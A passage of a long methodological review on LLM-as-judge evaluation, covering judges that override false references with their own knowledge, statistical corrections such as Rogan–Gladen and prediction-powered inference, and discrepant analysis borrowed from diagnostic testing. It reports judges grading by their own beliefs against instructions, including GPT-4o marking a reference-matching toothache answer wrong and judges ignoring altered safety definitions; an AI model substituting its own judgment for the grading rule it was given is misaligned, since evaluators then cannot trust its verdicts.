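Judges don't always grade an answer by working out their own and comparing the two. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied eleven judge models on 21 tasks without reference answers. Whether a judge could answer a question was only weakly related to whether it graded another model's answer correctly. The correlation rose by 0.35 on average when the prompt gave the judge its own answer as a reference. A judge's stored knowledge may therefore affect its verdict most when something in the texts plainly contradicts that knowledge, as a random swap does.

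### Better prompts and newer judges

Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o, acting as the judge, that the reference might differ from its knowledge and that it must grade by the reference alone. On science questions with random swaps, this instruction reduced the loss of accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1. Worked examples with false references left the loss almost unchanged, at 49.2 points.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the loss to 66.2 points, and taking a majority vote over several such answers only reduced it to 65.4. Reasoning also made GPT-4o slightly worse on random swaps in Natural Questions and FreshQA, but better on those in PopQA, where the loss fell from 27.1 points to 15.7. With plausible swaps, reasoning helped on all four datasets. It seems to hurt mainly when the false reference is so absurd that reasoning draws attention to it.

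Lee and colleagues write that all the judges lost substantial accuracy and that the weakness persists in more capable models, but their data support a narrower claim. Among models of the same type, more parameters didn't reliably help, and Qwen-2.5-32B lost more than Qwen-2.5-7B. But the problem had nearly disappeared on this task for GPT-5, from August 2025, which lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset and nothing on plausible swaps in PopQA.

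Training a model to reason may be part of the explanation. On science questions with random swaps, Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points, while its reasoning version lost 13.8. For the smaller Qwen-3-4B, the loss fell only from 44.3 to 40.0 points. Asking GPT-4o to reason mostly worsened its results on random swaps, so writing out the steps isn't enough by itself.

Sun and colleagues argue the opposite, that more advanced models may be worse judges. They inferred this from GPT-5.2's results on other tasks, without testing it as a judge. They relied especially on its steep loss of accuracy when it had to answer from memory and ignore a misleading passage. That loss came from following the text too closely, a different fault from overruling it. GPT-5.2's 31-point loss when it had to answer from an implausible passage is more relevant, but a judge only has to compare two texts, and GPT-5 did this well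 in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

Newer judges still have trouble with other conflicts between their instructions and their training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, gave thirteen judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, altered definitions of an unsafe request. One definition classified any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. On a multilingual set of prompts, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, although the new definitions required them to change over 15%.

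When Alloula and colleagues called the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. The judges evidently understood the definitions, but the word "safe" tied their verdicts to what they had learned in training. The word "correct" in Lee and colleagues' grading prompt might have a similar effect, because it normally means true. Asking whether the source *supports* a claim could make the task clearer, although Lee and colleagues didn't compare the two wordings.

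The biggest uncertainty is whether any of these rates apply to documents. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, with references that were often a single name or number. A long document gives more context for its mistakes, which might make a judge more likely to accept them. It is also harder to search, and a judge that fails to find the relevant passage might rely on memory instead. Lee and colleagues say their results don't establish what happens in summarisation.

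### Checking judges against people

Sun and colleagues ran a small check of GPT-4o as a judge of longer, free-text answers. The answers were based on passages, some of which contradicted the answering model's knowledge. Two people graded 50 of the answers that GPT-4o had graded. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and the people, and was 0.90 between the two people.

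One disagreement concerned the answer that recommended sandpaper and motor oil for toothache. The question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was yes. The model's answer stated that home treatment is usually enough, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. GPT-4o's objection to the advice was sensible, but it should have marked the answer correct because it matched the reference.

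With only 50 answers, the difference between 0.79 and 0.90 is roughly three or four verdicts, if chance agreement was between a third and a half. Sun and colleagues examined the disagreements and found a tendency to favour stored knowledge, but they don't report how many disagreements it explains.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* offers a much larger comparison in its experiment with Czech and Slovak records. The penalty for counterfactual records was 0.049 points with Kimi K3 as the judge but 0.177 with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. Both scored the same outputs, so the difference must come from the judges.

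The two judges also disagreed about what was wrong with the outputs. When the large models had classified a record as counterfactual, DeepSeek reported unsupported information in 10.7% of their outputs, compared with 3.2% when they had classified it as true. Kimi's figures were 0.7% and 0.6%. An evaluator using only DeepSeek would have concluded that models invent much more information when they don't believe the input.

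Kimi agreed better with human scores, but it wasn't neutral either. On 648 outputs that people had also scored, Kimi scored higher than the annotators by 0.35 points when the records were true, 0.25 when they were fictional, and 0.16 when they were counterfactual. Its leniency shrank by 0.19 points between true and counterfactual records, nearly four times the penalty that the experiment set out to measure. Subtracting this shift from the penalty would turn it into a small bonus, but that would overcorrect because the annotated sample was chosen to include many low-scoring outputs. Even so, the remaining effect is too small to separate from the judge's bias.

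Further checks don't support the explanation that Kimi marked down the counterfactual outputs because it identified them as false. When asked to classify the sentences, Kimi labelled 44% of the factual ones counterfactual. It scored the sentences it labelled counterfactual 0.33 points below those it labelled factual, while people scored the same two groups 0.57 points apart. Kimi was thus more lenient than people towards the sentences it labelled counterfactual. The facts were obscure, so its stored knowledge may have had little influence. The shrinking leniency could have another cause, such as the awkward wording that random substitutions produce.

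When the prompt disclosed whether each record was true, fictional or counterfactual, DeepSeek's average score rose by 0.148 points. The rise was 0.25 on counterfactual records and almost zero on true ones. But DeepSeek's agreement with people, measured by weighted kappa, fell from 0.592 to 0.499. Kimi's average score changed by 0.050, about as much as random variation between runs could explain. Telling the judge that a record is deliberately false therefore didn't fix the problem for either model.

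### Why high agreement didn't reveal the problem

A judge can agree well with human scorers on average while making more mistakes, or different ones, on one kind of input. DeepSeek's scores were within one point of the human scores for 81% of the outputs used to tune its prompt. On a second sample of 108 outputs that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, its weighted kappa fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71. This showed that DeepSeek was the less reliable judge, but not whether either judge was biased against counterfactual records. To find such a bias, the researchers had to compare judge and human scores separately for each kind of record.

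Ordinary validation sets make the problem harder to see because most of their sources are right. If 2% of claims rest on source errors, a judge that misjudges all of them can still agree with perfect labels 98% of the time. With GPT-4o's values of $g$ and $h$ from the table, a judge would agree with perfect labels on 92% of model A's claims and still report more than three times the true rate of unfaithfulness.

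Checking individual verdicts from normal use can miss this problem too. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a manual check of 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which found one error. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer that was true under another reading of an ambiguous question. One error in 30 is reassuring for similar questions, but it can't be used to predict the judge's error rate on a set of documents with many mistakes.

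*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that a weak judge with high-quality references agreed with people more than a stronger judge with model-written references did. The common advice to give judges better references is good when the references are correct, but this result doesn't show whether a judge would follow a reference it had reason to reject.

Alloula and colleagues show the difficulty most directly. Their judges were about as accurate with no safety definition as with the standard one, so a judge could agree closely with people on that test while ignoring the definition completely. The judges that adapted best to new definitions were not consistently the ones that agreed best with people.

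Epidemiologists call this *differential misclassification*, meaning that a test's error rates differ between the groups being compared. Here the groups are claims that rest on accurate parts of the source and claims that rest on its mistakes. A judge with GPT-4o's rates and no other faults would have a specificity of 100% for the first group but only 14% for the second. Its overall specificity would then depend on the model under evaluation, at 91.6% for model A and 97.1% for model B.

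The corrections described earlier can fix this kind of error only if the evaluator applies them to each group separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes such a method, which allows a judge's error rates to vary across outputs.

Uneven error rates can also affect comparisons that don't involve false sources. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5 with a Llama model on 30 questions that the supplied text only partly answers. When Haiku was the judge, it scored its own answers 0.10 higher than Llama's, and the 95% interval just excluded zero. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, the difference was −0.02 and the interval included zero. Haiku may have favoured its own answers, or it may have been lenient about a fault that was more common in them.

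Experiments with seeded errors are the most exposed to this bias, because every claim of interest may rest on a false statement. If $e$ is 100%, the full bias is $gf-hc$. Model A, which copies 95% of source errors, would be unfaithful on 5% of such claims, but a judge with GPT-4o's rates would mark 86% as unfaithful. The Wikipedia experiment largely avoided this bias because its string search doesn't use stored knowledge.

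## Can a measured faithfulness rate be corrected for the judge's errors?

Epidemiologists often estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula that recovers the true rate from the share of positive results and the test's sensitivity and specificity. An evaluator can use the same formula to correct a judge's count of unfaithful claims. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the claims being evaluated as on the claims people used to check the judge, and mistakes in the source can change those rates.

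### The Rogan–Gladen formula

Let $U$ be the true share of claims that are unfaithful and $r$ the share that the judge flags. The judge flags a share $Se$ of the unfaithful claims and, by mistake, a share $1-Sp$ of the faithful ones:

$$r = Se\,U+(1-Sp)(1-U)$$

Solving for $U$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

$$U=\frac{r+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

The denominator is Youden's index, $J$, so the formula fails for a judge whose index is zero.

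Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, and 3% of a model's claims are unfaithful. The judge flags 5.46% of the claims, and more than half of those flags are false alarms. The formula gives (0.0546 − 0.03) / 0.82, or 3.0%, which is the true rate.

The corrections described earlier adjust a detector's measured accuracy for mistakes in the human labels. Here the evaluator trusts the human labels and adjusts the model's score for the judge's mistakes.

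Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied the formula to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026, first appeared in November 2025). They observe that evaluators commonly report the judge's raw score, which is usually biased. The judge in the example would overstate any unfaithfulness rate below about 17% and understate any rate above it, so differences between models would look smaller than they are.

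The error rates come from a *calibration set*, a collection of claims that have both verdicts from the judge and labels from people. Comparing the two gives estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

An evaluator who only needs a pass or fail result can adjust the threshold instead of the score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. With the judge in the example, a limit of 5% on unfaithful claims becomes a limit of 7.1% on flagged claims.

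### How precise is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate is uncertain because the evaluator has a limited number of verdicts and a limited number of human labels. Let $N$ be the number of claims that the judge scores, and let $m_F$ and $m_U$ be the numbers of calibration claims that people labelled faithful and unfaithful. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{r(1-r)}{N}+\frac{(1-U)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_F}+\frac{U^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_U}\right]$$

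A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary observations to each count, which makes the interval more reliable in small samples. In their simulations, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate.

In the example, 1,000 verdicts and 100 human labels of each kind give an estimate of 3.0% plus or minus 4.3 percentage points, which doesn't rule out zero. Collecting a million verdicts only narrows the margin of error to 4.0 points. Keeping the original 1,000 verdicts but increasing the number of faithful calibration claims from 100 to 1,000 narrows it to 2.1 points. Most claims are faithful, so a small error in the estimated specificity has a large effect on the estimate.

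An evaluator with human labels could also ignore the judge and report the share of claims that people marked unfaithful. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than this, assuming an unlimited supply of verdicts. The condition is hard to meet when unfaithful claims are rare, as they usually are. If 3% of claims are unfaithful and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 97%. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on which of two responses is better, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on the AlpacaEval benchmark.

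### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, corrects the judge's flagged rate directly. The evaluator has people label a random sample of the claims, subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on that sample, and then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on all the claims. If the judge flags 8% of the sample and people flag 3%, the evaluator subtracts five percentage points.

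A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge more or less weight depending on how informative it is:

$$U=\bar{y}+\lambda\,(r-r_{cal})$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the share of the labelled sample that people mark unfaithful, $r_{cal}$ is the share of the same sample that the judge flags, and $\lambda$ is the weight that minimises the variance. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human labels.

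With 500 random human labels and unlimited verdicts from the judge in the example, the 95% intervals around the true rate of 3% are roughly as follows:

| Method | Width on each side |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.9 points |
| PPI | 1.6 points |
| PPI++ | 1.2 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the labelled cases are a random sample, PPI is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is even more precise. The paper also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI, and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The differences are so large partly because the judges were poor, with $J$ between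 0.14 and 0.46, and Rogan–Gladen divides by $J$.

PPI loses its advantage when the labelled cases are not a random sample of the output. Suppose the evaluator calibrates the judge in the example on a benchmark where half the claims are unfaithful. The judge flags 44% of the benchmark's claims, six points below the true rate, so PPI adds six points to the 5.5% it flagged in the real output and gives 11.5%, nearly four times the output's true rate. Rogan–Gladen still gives 3.0%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the benchmark as on the real output. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that varied the share of correct answers in the calibration set.

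The better method therefore depends on where the labels come from. PPI++ is better for an evaluator who can label a random sample of the output being evaluated. Rogan–Gladen is better for reusing older labels, if the judge's error rates are stable. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of PPI also assume that earlier results don't influence which cases people label.

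### When source errors change the judge

Now suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97% only on *sound claims*, which are about things the source gets right. On *false-source claims*, which rest on a source error, the judge's own knowledge interferes, lowering its sensitivity to 50% and its specificity to 70%. The judge scores 1,000 claims from each of two hypothetical models. Model A copies most source errors, and model B silently corrects most of them. The evaluator has calibrated the judge only on sound documents.

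| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of 900 sound claims | 49.1 | 63.9 |
| Flagged, of 100 false-source claims | 31.0 | 44.0 |
| Judge's raw rate | 8.0% | 10.8% |
| Rate after the Rogan–Gladen correction | 6.1% | 9.5% |
| True unfaithfulness rate | 3.2% | 11.5% |

The correction brings model A's score closer to the truth but moves model B's further away, from 0.7 points too low to 2.0 points too low. The true gap between the models is 8.3 points, but the corrected gap is only 3.4. Adding labels from sound documents would only narrow the confidence intervals around the wrong values.

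Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact bias that arises when an evaluator applies error rates from one set of cases to another. Their work concerns agents that carry out tasks in many steps, but the algebra is the same. As before, $e$ is the share of claims that rest on source errors and $f$ is the share of those errors that the model copies. With the subscript 1 for sound claims and 2 for false-source claims, the bias becomes

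$$\frac{e}{J_1}\Big[f\,(Sp_1-Sp_2)-(1-f)(Se_1-Se_2)\Big]$$

Extra false alarms on faithful copies raise the score, while extra misses on silent corrections and new errors lower it. With these error rates, the two effects cancel for a model that copies about 56% of source errors. The score is too high for models that copy more than that and too low for models that copy less.

### Correcting each group separately

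The evaluator can avoid this bias by applying the formula to each group separately, using that group's error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest this when something other than the true label, such as the length of the response, affects the judge.

For model A, the judge flags 5.46% of the sound claims, which gives a corrected rate of 3.0%. It flags 31% of the false-source claims, which gives a corrected rate of (0.31 − 0.30) / 0.20, or 5.0%. Weighting the groups by 0.9 and 0.1 gives the true total of 3.2%. For model B, the corrected group rates are 5.0% and 70%, and the total is 11.5%.

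The correction assumes that the evaluator knows the judge's error rates exactly. For false-source claims, the denominator is only 0.2, so any error in the numerator is multiplied by five. If the evaluator estimates the specificity as 72% instead of 70%, model A's corrected rate in this group rises from 5.0% to 13.6%. An estimate of 68% makes it −5.6%. The effect on model A's overall rate is much smaller, because only a tenth of the claims belong to this group. The overall rate is 4.1% with the higher estimate and 2.1% with the lower one. In an experiment on seeded errors, the full effect remains because there are no claims from sound sources to dilute it.

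Suppose the evaluator can collect 1,000 human labels and has unlimited judge verdicts. With 250 labels of each kind in each group, separate correction gives 3.2% ± 3.5 points for model A and 11.5% ± 3.2 points for model B. If people instead label 500 random claims from each model, PPI++ gives margins of about 1.4 and 2.2 points, and nobody has to sort the claims by whether the source is right. Separate correction makes sense when the evaluator wants to reuse the calibration for more models or to know how a model treats source errors.

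In practice, calibration sets are often too small to correct the judge separately for each dataset or system. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often language models recommend items that aren't in the catalogue they are supposed to use, and corrects the judge separately for each catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, people had labelled only three items as outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration cases for each of two systems, and its interval for the corrected difference between them ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

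Dividing the cases into many groups makes the shortage worse. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues with 48 groups and 4,800 calibration labels, only about 80% of the cases were in groups with at least five labels of each kind. Correcting each group separately still left an average error of 7.7 points. A method related to PPI that used human labels on a random 12% of the cases had an average error of about 2 points.

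Some judges' scores can't be corrected when the sources are false. In the earlier experiment with random false reference answers to science questions, GPT-4o's error rates give a $J$ of almost exactly zero. GPT-5's error rates give a $J$ of about 0.91, so its scores would need little correction.

The judge's error rates may differ between models even within the false-source group, because its 50% sensitivity is an average over silent corrections and new errors. If the judge catches 85% of new errors but only about 47% of silent corrections, its sensitivity is 50% for model B and 70% for model A, which makes few silent corrections. Using 50% for both would raise model A's overall estimate from 3.2% to 3.7%.

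### Reusing one calibration for several models

Human labels are expensive, so evaluators want to calibrate a judge once and use the result for every model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this approach on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers ($J$ = 0.09) than Qwen's ($J$ = 0.38).

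| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration per model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, one calibration per model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and its confidence interval did not reflect the error. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful. The PPI++ estimate had the right direction, but its interval narrowly excluded the true value.

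Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. A large difference means that the models shouldn't share a calibration, but a small one doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction gave Gemma a deficit of 8.9 points when the two models were nearly tied. Using PPI++ with a shared calibration doesn't avoid this problem, because the weight that removes the bias is then $1/J$, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

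Successive versions of the same system can also differ too much to share a calibration. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared 20 pairs of coding-agent versions on 250 programming tasks, using software test results as the reference. Correcting each new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Li shows why this can happen. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, its raw verdicts understate the difference between them, and the correction fixes that. If the error rates change, the correction enlarges the resulting bias by dividing it by the old version's $J$. This is worst when the two versions are close, because there is little understatement to fix. The increase to 19.5 points also includes sampling noise, which the formula amplifies even when a judge is stable, so it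 doesn't reflect only changes in the judge.

These tests show that a judge's error rates can vary between models even when nobody has tampered with the inputs, though none of the tests involved faithfulness to a false source. An evaluator has an additional reason to expect such variation when comparing a model that copies source errors with one that corrects them.

### When the judge misses most failures

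In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an automatic check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems and the check caught two. In another batch of 100 conversations, people found 23 defects and the check flagged nothing. When a check flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives a rate of zero or less, whatever the true rate is.

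If the check had flagged 10% of conversations, a sensitivity of 18% to 22% and a specificity of 95% to 100% would imply a true rate between 29% and 56%. Zhang and colleagues present this only as an illustration, because they hadn't measured specificity and had measured sensitivity on recurring problems instead of individual conversations.

They conclude that when a check flags nothing, we learn nothing about the true rate. This is too strong if the check's sensitivity is known to be above zero. With a sensitivity of 20%, finding no flags in 100 independent cases would still put the true rate below about 15%, at 95% confidence. In this batch, however, the sensitivity might have been zero.

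The failure also had little to do with the judge's ability. The judge noted suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations, but the software did not use these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator should therefore calibrate the final output of the whole scoring system, including any threshold or rule applied after the judge.

### Using bounds instead of exact error rates

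An evaluator who can't measure the judge's error rates precisely may still be able to bound them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) shows that bounds on sensitivity and specificity give bounds on the true rate. The lowest possible rate is calculated from the highest sensitivity and the lowest specificity, and reversing both choices gives the highest possible rate.

Suppose the evaluator knows only that on sound claims the judge's sensitivity is between 80% and 90% and its specificity between 96% and 98%. On false-source claims, the ranges are 45% to 55% and 65% to 75%. Model A's unfaithfulness rate must then be between 1.5% and 7.0%, and model B's between 7.7% and 15.4%. These ranges are wide, but they don't overlap, so the evaluator can conclude that model A is more faithful. (This ignores sampling error in the judge's flagged rates.)

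Without any labels for false-source claims, the evaluator has to allow for any rate from 0% to 100% in that group. Ameur and colleagues show how to turn this into a range for the overall rate, which is 2.7% to 12.7% for model A and 4.5% to 14.5% for model B. The width of each range equals $e$, so missing labels add little uncertainty if source errors affect only 1% or 2% of claims. Here they affect 10%, and the ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't tell which model is better.

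*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* limits the judge's error rates to set intervals to produce a steadier single estimate rather than a range. Within those limits, it estimates the true rate and the error rates by finding the values that best fit the human labels and the judge's verdicts. This reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and a version that grouped cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

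This method reduces the need for human labels but still requires some, because its intervals usually come from them. If the intervals are wrong, the estimate is biased. Grouping by confidence may also fail to separate sound claims from false-source claims, because a judge can be very confident that a faithful copy of an error is wrong.

### What the calibration set must contain

Correcting for false sources with Rogan–Gladen requires a calibration set that has both faithful and unfaithful claims from true sources and from false ones. If false-source claims make up 2% of the output, a random sample of 1,000 labeled claims will include only about 20 of them, and perhaps just one or two of a kind that the model rarely produces. The evaluator therefore has to search for source errors or plant them.

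The best mix of calibration labels depends on how the model behaves. For model A's false-source claims, the best split under the variance formula is about 17 labels on faithful copies for every label on an unfaithful claim, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity. For model B, it is about five labels on unfaithful claims for every two on faithful copies. A calibration set used for both models therefore needs many labels of both kinds.

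The annotators also have to apply the same definition of faithfulness, because errors in their labels carry over into the judge's calibration (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the corrected rate depended heavily on whose labels were used. A model labelled 23.3% of the posts educational. The Rogan–Gladen correction changed this to 12.7% using one annotator's labels, 24.0% using another's, and 19.5% using the final agreed labels.

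To measure faithfulness, annotators need instructions to compare each claim only with the source and to ignore whether the source is true. If they instead marked false claims as unfaithful and true claims as faithful, PPI would correct the judge towards truth rather than faithfulness. With enough labels, its estimates would approach the models' rates of false claims, which put model B ahead.

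## Does it help to recheck disagreements or combine several standards?

Using a better method to recheck only the cases where a test disagrees with an imperfect reference standard finds errors in the standard, but it biases the test's score upwards because nobody rechecks the cases where the two agree on a wrong answer. Medical researchers call this *discrepant analysis*. They apply a third test, the *resolver*, only to the disagreements and change the reference result wherever the resolver contradicts it. Evaluators of language models do much the same when they reread only the items where a model's answer differs from the answer key.

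### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Laboratories used to diagnose chlamydia by growing the bacterium in cell culture. Culture almost never gives a false positive, but it misses some infections. When more sensitive tests appeared, many of their apparent false positives were infections that culture had missed. Discrepant analysis, in use since at least 1984, seemed a fair way to count these results as correct.

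Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, work through results for 324 specimens from clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an immunoassay, which detects bacterial proteins, and the test used to resolve disagreements was PCR, which detects bacterial DNA.

| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| Immunoassay positive | 20 | 7 (PCR positive: 4) |
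| Immunoassay negative | 3 (PCR positive: 2) | 294 (PCR positive: 2) |

The immunoassay's sensitivity was 20 out of 23, or 87.0%, when measured against culture alone. Discrepant analysis uses PCR to retest the ten specimens on which the immunoassay and culture disagreed, which raises sensitivity to 24 out of 26, or 92.3%, and specificity from 97.7% to 99.0%. But PCR also found two infections among the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests. Counting those two as missed infections lowers sensitivity to 24 out of 28, or 85.7%, below the original 87.0%.

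Hadgu (1996) argued in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the method's estimates are too high even if the resolver is perfect. Schachter, Stamm and Quinn (1996) joined the exchange in *The Lancet* with *Discrepant analysis and screening for Chlamydia trachomatis*, and Schachter was still defending the method in 2001. According to Alonzo and Pepe, some researchers kept using it because they considered its problems more acceptable than those of culture alone. Others argued that at least its estimates of specificity were nearly unbiased. Hadgu (2001) rejected this argument in *Discrepant analysis* and objected on principle to letting a new test help determine who has the disease.

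The defenders were partly right. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, point out that discrepant analysis always gives figures at least as high as the original ones, but either set can be closer to the truth. The chlamydia data also partly support the argument about specificity. Most people tested were uninfected, so a few hidden infections among the 294 barely affect specificity, but they greatly affect sensitivity.

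The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against rechecking only the disagreements in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007). In its example of 220 patients, a new test and an imperfect comparison test agree on 211 (95.9%), and rechecking the nine disagreements raises this to 219 (99.5%). But the two tests agree on a wrong result for seven patients, who are not rechecked. After the recheck, the new test's sensitivity appears to be 97.8%, but it is actually 86.3%.

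The FDA adds that even a coin flip would improve the agreement. In this example, flipping a coin for each disagreement would raise it to about 98% on average, because results can move from disagreement to agreement but never back. The FDA's non-binding guidance tells researchers to report the original table and not to revise it by rechecking only the disagreements. Some researchers have continued to do so. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert CT/NG Test*, from 2022, gives a sensitivity of 99.4% for chlamydia in cervical swabs after DNA sequencing of the 32 disagreements, 19 of which were resolved in favour of the new test.

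### The same recheck on a model's score

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A model answers 855 of the other 950 correctly. On the 50, it gives the key's wrong answer 30 times and the right answer 20 times. Its true score is 87.5% (875 correct answers), but it matches the key 885 times, so its initial score is 88.5%.

Now an expert who makes no mistakes rechecks the 115 disagreements and finds the 20 right answers that the key had marked wrong, which raises the score to 90.5%. The 30 shared errors still count as correct because the expert rechecks only disagreements, so the error in the score grows from one percentage point to three.

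The rechecked score also hides differences between models. The cases in the table differ only in what the model does on the 50 questions with wrong keys.

| Repeats the key's error | Gives the right answer | True score | First score | Score after the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 86.0% | 90.0% | 90.5% |
| 30 | 20 | 87.5% | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 45 | 90.0% | 86.0% | 90.5% |

All three models get the same score because, after the recheck, a model gets credit whether it repeats a wrong key or correctly contradicts it.

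Let $b$ be the share of questions with wrong keys, $s$ the share of those where the model repeats the key's error, and $t$ the share where it is right. The first score is too high by $b(s-t)$ and the rechecked score by $bs$, so rechecking disagreements makes the score more accurate only if $t$ is more than twice $s$. That is plausible for long calculations, where separate mistakes rarely produce the same wrong number. It is less plausible for multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option, and least plausible when the model and the key rely on the same source. If the key comes from a mistaken web page and the model reads that page, $s$ may be close to 1, and there will be few disagreements to recheck.

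Rechecking disagreements against the facts is especially misleading when the evaluator wants to measure faithfulness. Suppose all 1,000 answer keys correctly record what the supplied documents contain, but 50 are factually wrong because the documents are. The model is faithful on 885 questions and factually accurate on 875. An evaluator who rechecks the disagreements against the facts gets 905, the number of answers that are faithful or true. That score counts both inherited errors and silent corrections as successes, so it measures neither faithfulness nor accuracy. To measure faithfulness, the evaluator has to recheck against the documents.

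### Which cases do benchmark audits recheck?

Recent audits show that answer keys can contain many errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) covers 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts. In the audit run, answers to 98 questions were rejected. The auditors attributed 86 of these rejections to errors in the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. Dropping the 86 questions raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average score over four attempts from 47.3% to 78.7%.

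The auditors dropped only questions that had a rejected answer. Since the benchmark was at fault in nearly nine in ten rejections, the other 104 questions are probably not all sound. The published percentages also imply that GPT-5.6 Sol had matched the official answer in at least one of four attempts on seven of the 86 dropped questions. Models evidently match faulty keys sometimes, and selecting questions by rejected answers will tend to miss the keys they match most consistently. The large rise in the score is probably mostly real, but 78.7% may still be somewhat too high.

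The same auditors found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory. They repaired 29 and dropped one. Repairing an answer key is better than dropping the question if the evaluator then regrades every answer, because a model that matched the old key loses credit for that answer.

In *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the right final answer to 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations. Graders had first marked several of its answers wrong, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. Rechecking these disagreements provides no evidence about the answers that matched from the start. Independent slips in a long calculation seldom produce the same result, so shared errors are unlikely here, though a model and a physicist could both rely on the same faulty formula from the literature. As scores approach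 100%, rechecking only the disagreements covers almost none of the benchmark.

*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark of theoretical physics research problems, has a better rule. If an answer disagrees with the reference solution, graders check both against the published question and apply any resulting decision to all models. In one problem, "logarithmic derivatives with respect to N" could mean derivatives with respect to N or to its logarithm, so graders accepted either, as long as the answer stated its convention and used it consistently. When several models are tested, one model's disagreement can reveal an error in the reference solution that another model had matched, which can lower the second model's score. Graders still miss errors that every model shares with the reference solution.

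Audits of faithfulness labels have the same gap. In the review by Seo and colleagues described earlier, language models flagged 344 of 1,749 examples for people to reread. The other 1,405 labels stayed as they were, including any on which the models and the original annotators had made the same mistake.

### Rechecking a sample of the agreements

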